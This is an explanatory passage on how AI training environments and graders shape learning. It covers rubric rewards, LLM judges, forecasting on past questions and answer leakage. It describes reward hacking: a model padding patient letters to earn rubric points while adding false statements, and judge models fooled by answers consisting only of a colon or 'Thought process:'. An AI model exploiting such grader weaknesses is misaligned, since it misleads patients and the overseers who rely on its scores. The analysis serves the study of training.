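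Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ordinary training may also look better than it should because the shifts in the benchmarks are too mild. If a misleading cue reverses between L and T, the models that exploit it best in L should do worst in T. On most popular benchmarks, the models that do best in L also do best in T, so the cue probably still helps in T and a method that discards it has nothing to gain. This is a good objection to dismissing stable relations as unimportant, but it gives developers no reliable method for finding them, so ordinary training on more varied data is the sensible default for now.

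### Grading work that has no answer key

All these remedies assume there is a way to tell whether a result was good. Code can be checked with a test suite, but a letter to a patient can't. One response is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, and have a language model check each answer against it. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 medical conversations with over 48,000 criteria that 262 physicians helped write.

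Rubrics of this sort can also provide the reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a separate rubric for each question. On a set of HealthBench conversations, their best version scored more than a quarter higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a single overall rating. The comparison somewhat favors rubrics because HealthBench itself grades by rubric, and it doesn't measure whether patients would have been better off.

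A rubric supplies feedback where there was none, but anything it omits becomes a case of reward misspecification. Suppose a rubric gives a point for each useful fact in a letter to a patient and has no penalty for false statements. Each extra sentence has a 30 percent chance of earning a point and a 10 percent chance of being false. On average, a model that adds 20 sentences gains six points and tells the patient two false things. Someone who reads the letters can add a penalty, but only after noticing the problem.

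The grader can also fail even when the criteria are sound. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models used as graders often accepted answers consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". Human examiners can be fooled too, but a model in training makes far more attempts than a student does, so it is likely to find such a weakness. Its reward will then rise as its work gets worse.

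### Practicing on the past

Outcomes are an excellent way to grade forecasts, but they may take months to arrive. Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on questions whose outcomes are already known, giving it only information from before the outcome. Luck as well as skill affects whether each answer is right, but the feedback is still useful. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who says 100 percent can expect 0.30, which is worse, so over many questions the score rewards honest probabilities.

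In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on settled questions from a prediction market. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated their questions automatically from news reports and found that the gains in calibration carried over to other benchmarks.

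The model's training data may already include the outcomes it is asked to forecast. Leaked answers inflate its score, as they do on other benchmarks, and they do more harm when the model is trained on these questions. Training then rewards recalling an outcome more than reasoning about it, so the model learns to rely on recall and to give high confidence to what it recalls, even though real forecasting questions have no outcome to recall.

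Later information can reach a model even when its practice questions stop at the right date, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). A search engine limited to articles from before a certain day may return pages that someone edited later, or rank them by what has since become important. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects settled questions, and one is whether a law will be repealed before 2030. It can only have been settled this early if the answer is yes.

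Chandak and colleagues reduced the first of these risks by replacing live search with a stored collection of news articles. Using only questions about future events, as ForecastBench does, would avoid the problem but make training slow. A developer who needs thousands of graded answers quickly has to use questions about past events, and therefore has to check how much the model has already read about them.

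### Who gets to choose the experience?

Developers have far more control over a learner's experience than most professionals have over their own. In 2019, OpenAI taught its robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Developers can also restart a task, or discard a model that learned something bad and start again from a saved copy. An emergency doctor, by contrast, treats whichever patients arrive, treats each of them once, and keeps whatever habits result.

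Some professions arrange their own practice. Pilots, for example, rehearse engine failures in simulators instead of waiting to learn from real ones. But a trainer can't undo a pilot's bad habit the way a machine learning developer can restore an earlier saved version of a model.

Even with this control, people have to work out what to put in the learning setting. OpenAI could have varied how its simulated objects rolled as easily as it varied their weight, and the letter-grading rubric could have penalized false statements from the start, but someone first had to see that these things mattered. Data from T can reveal a difference that no one predicted, as the recordings in *ASAP* did, but only if the difference occurs while someone is recording.

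Making L easier to learn from can also make it less like T. Schmidt and Bjork argued in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (1992) that conditions that improve people's performance during training can make them perform worse later. Learners who get feedback after every attempt often improve quickly, but once the feedback stops they do worse than learners who got it less often, apparently because they have come to depend on it. Frequent feedback makes L kinder by the usual standards, but it also makes L less like T, where learners have to perform without it.

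Simulated tasks can have a similar drawback. They are cheap and safe to run in large numbers, but they may be part of the reason Anthropic's models mistook real companies' networks for an exercise.
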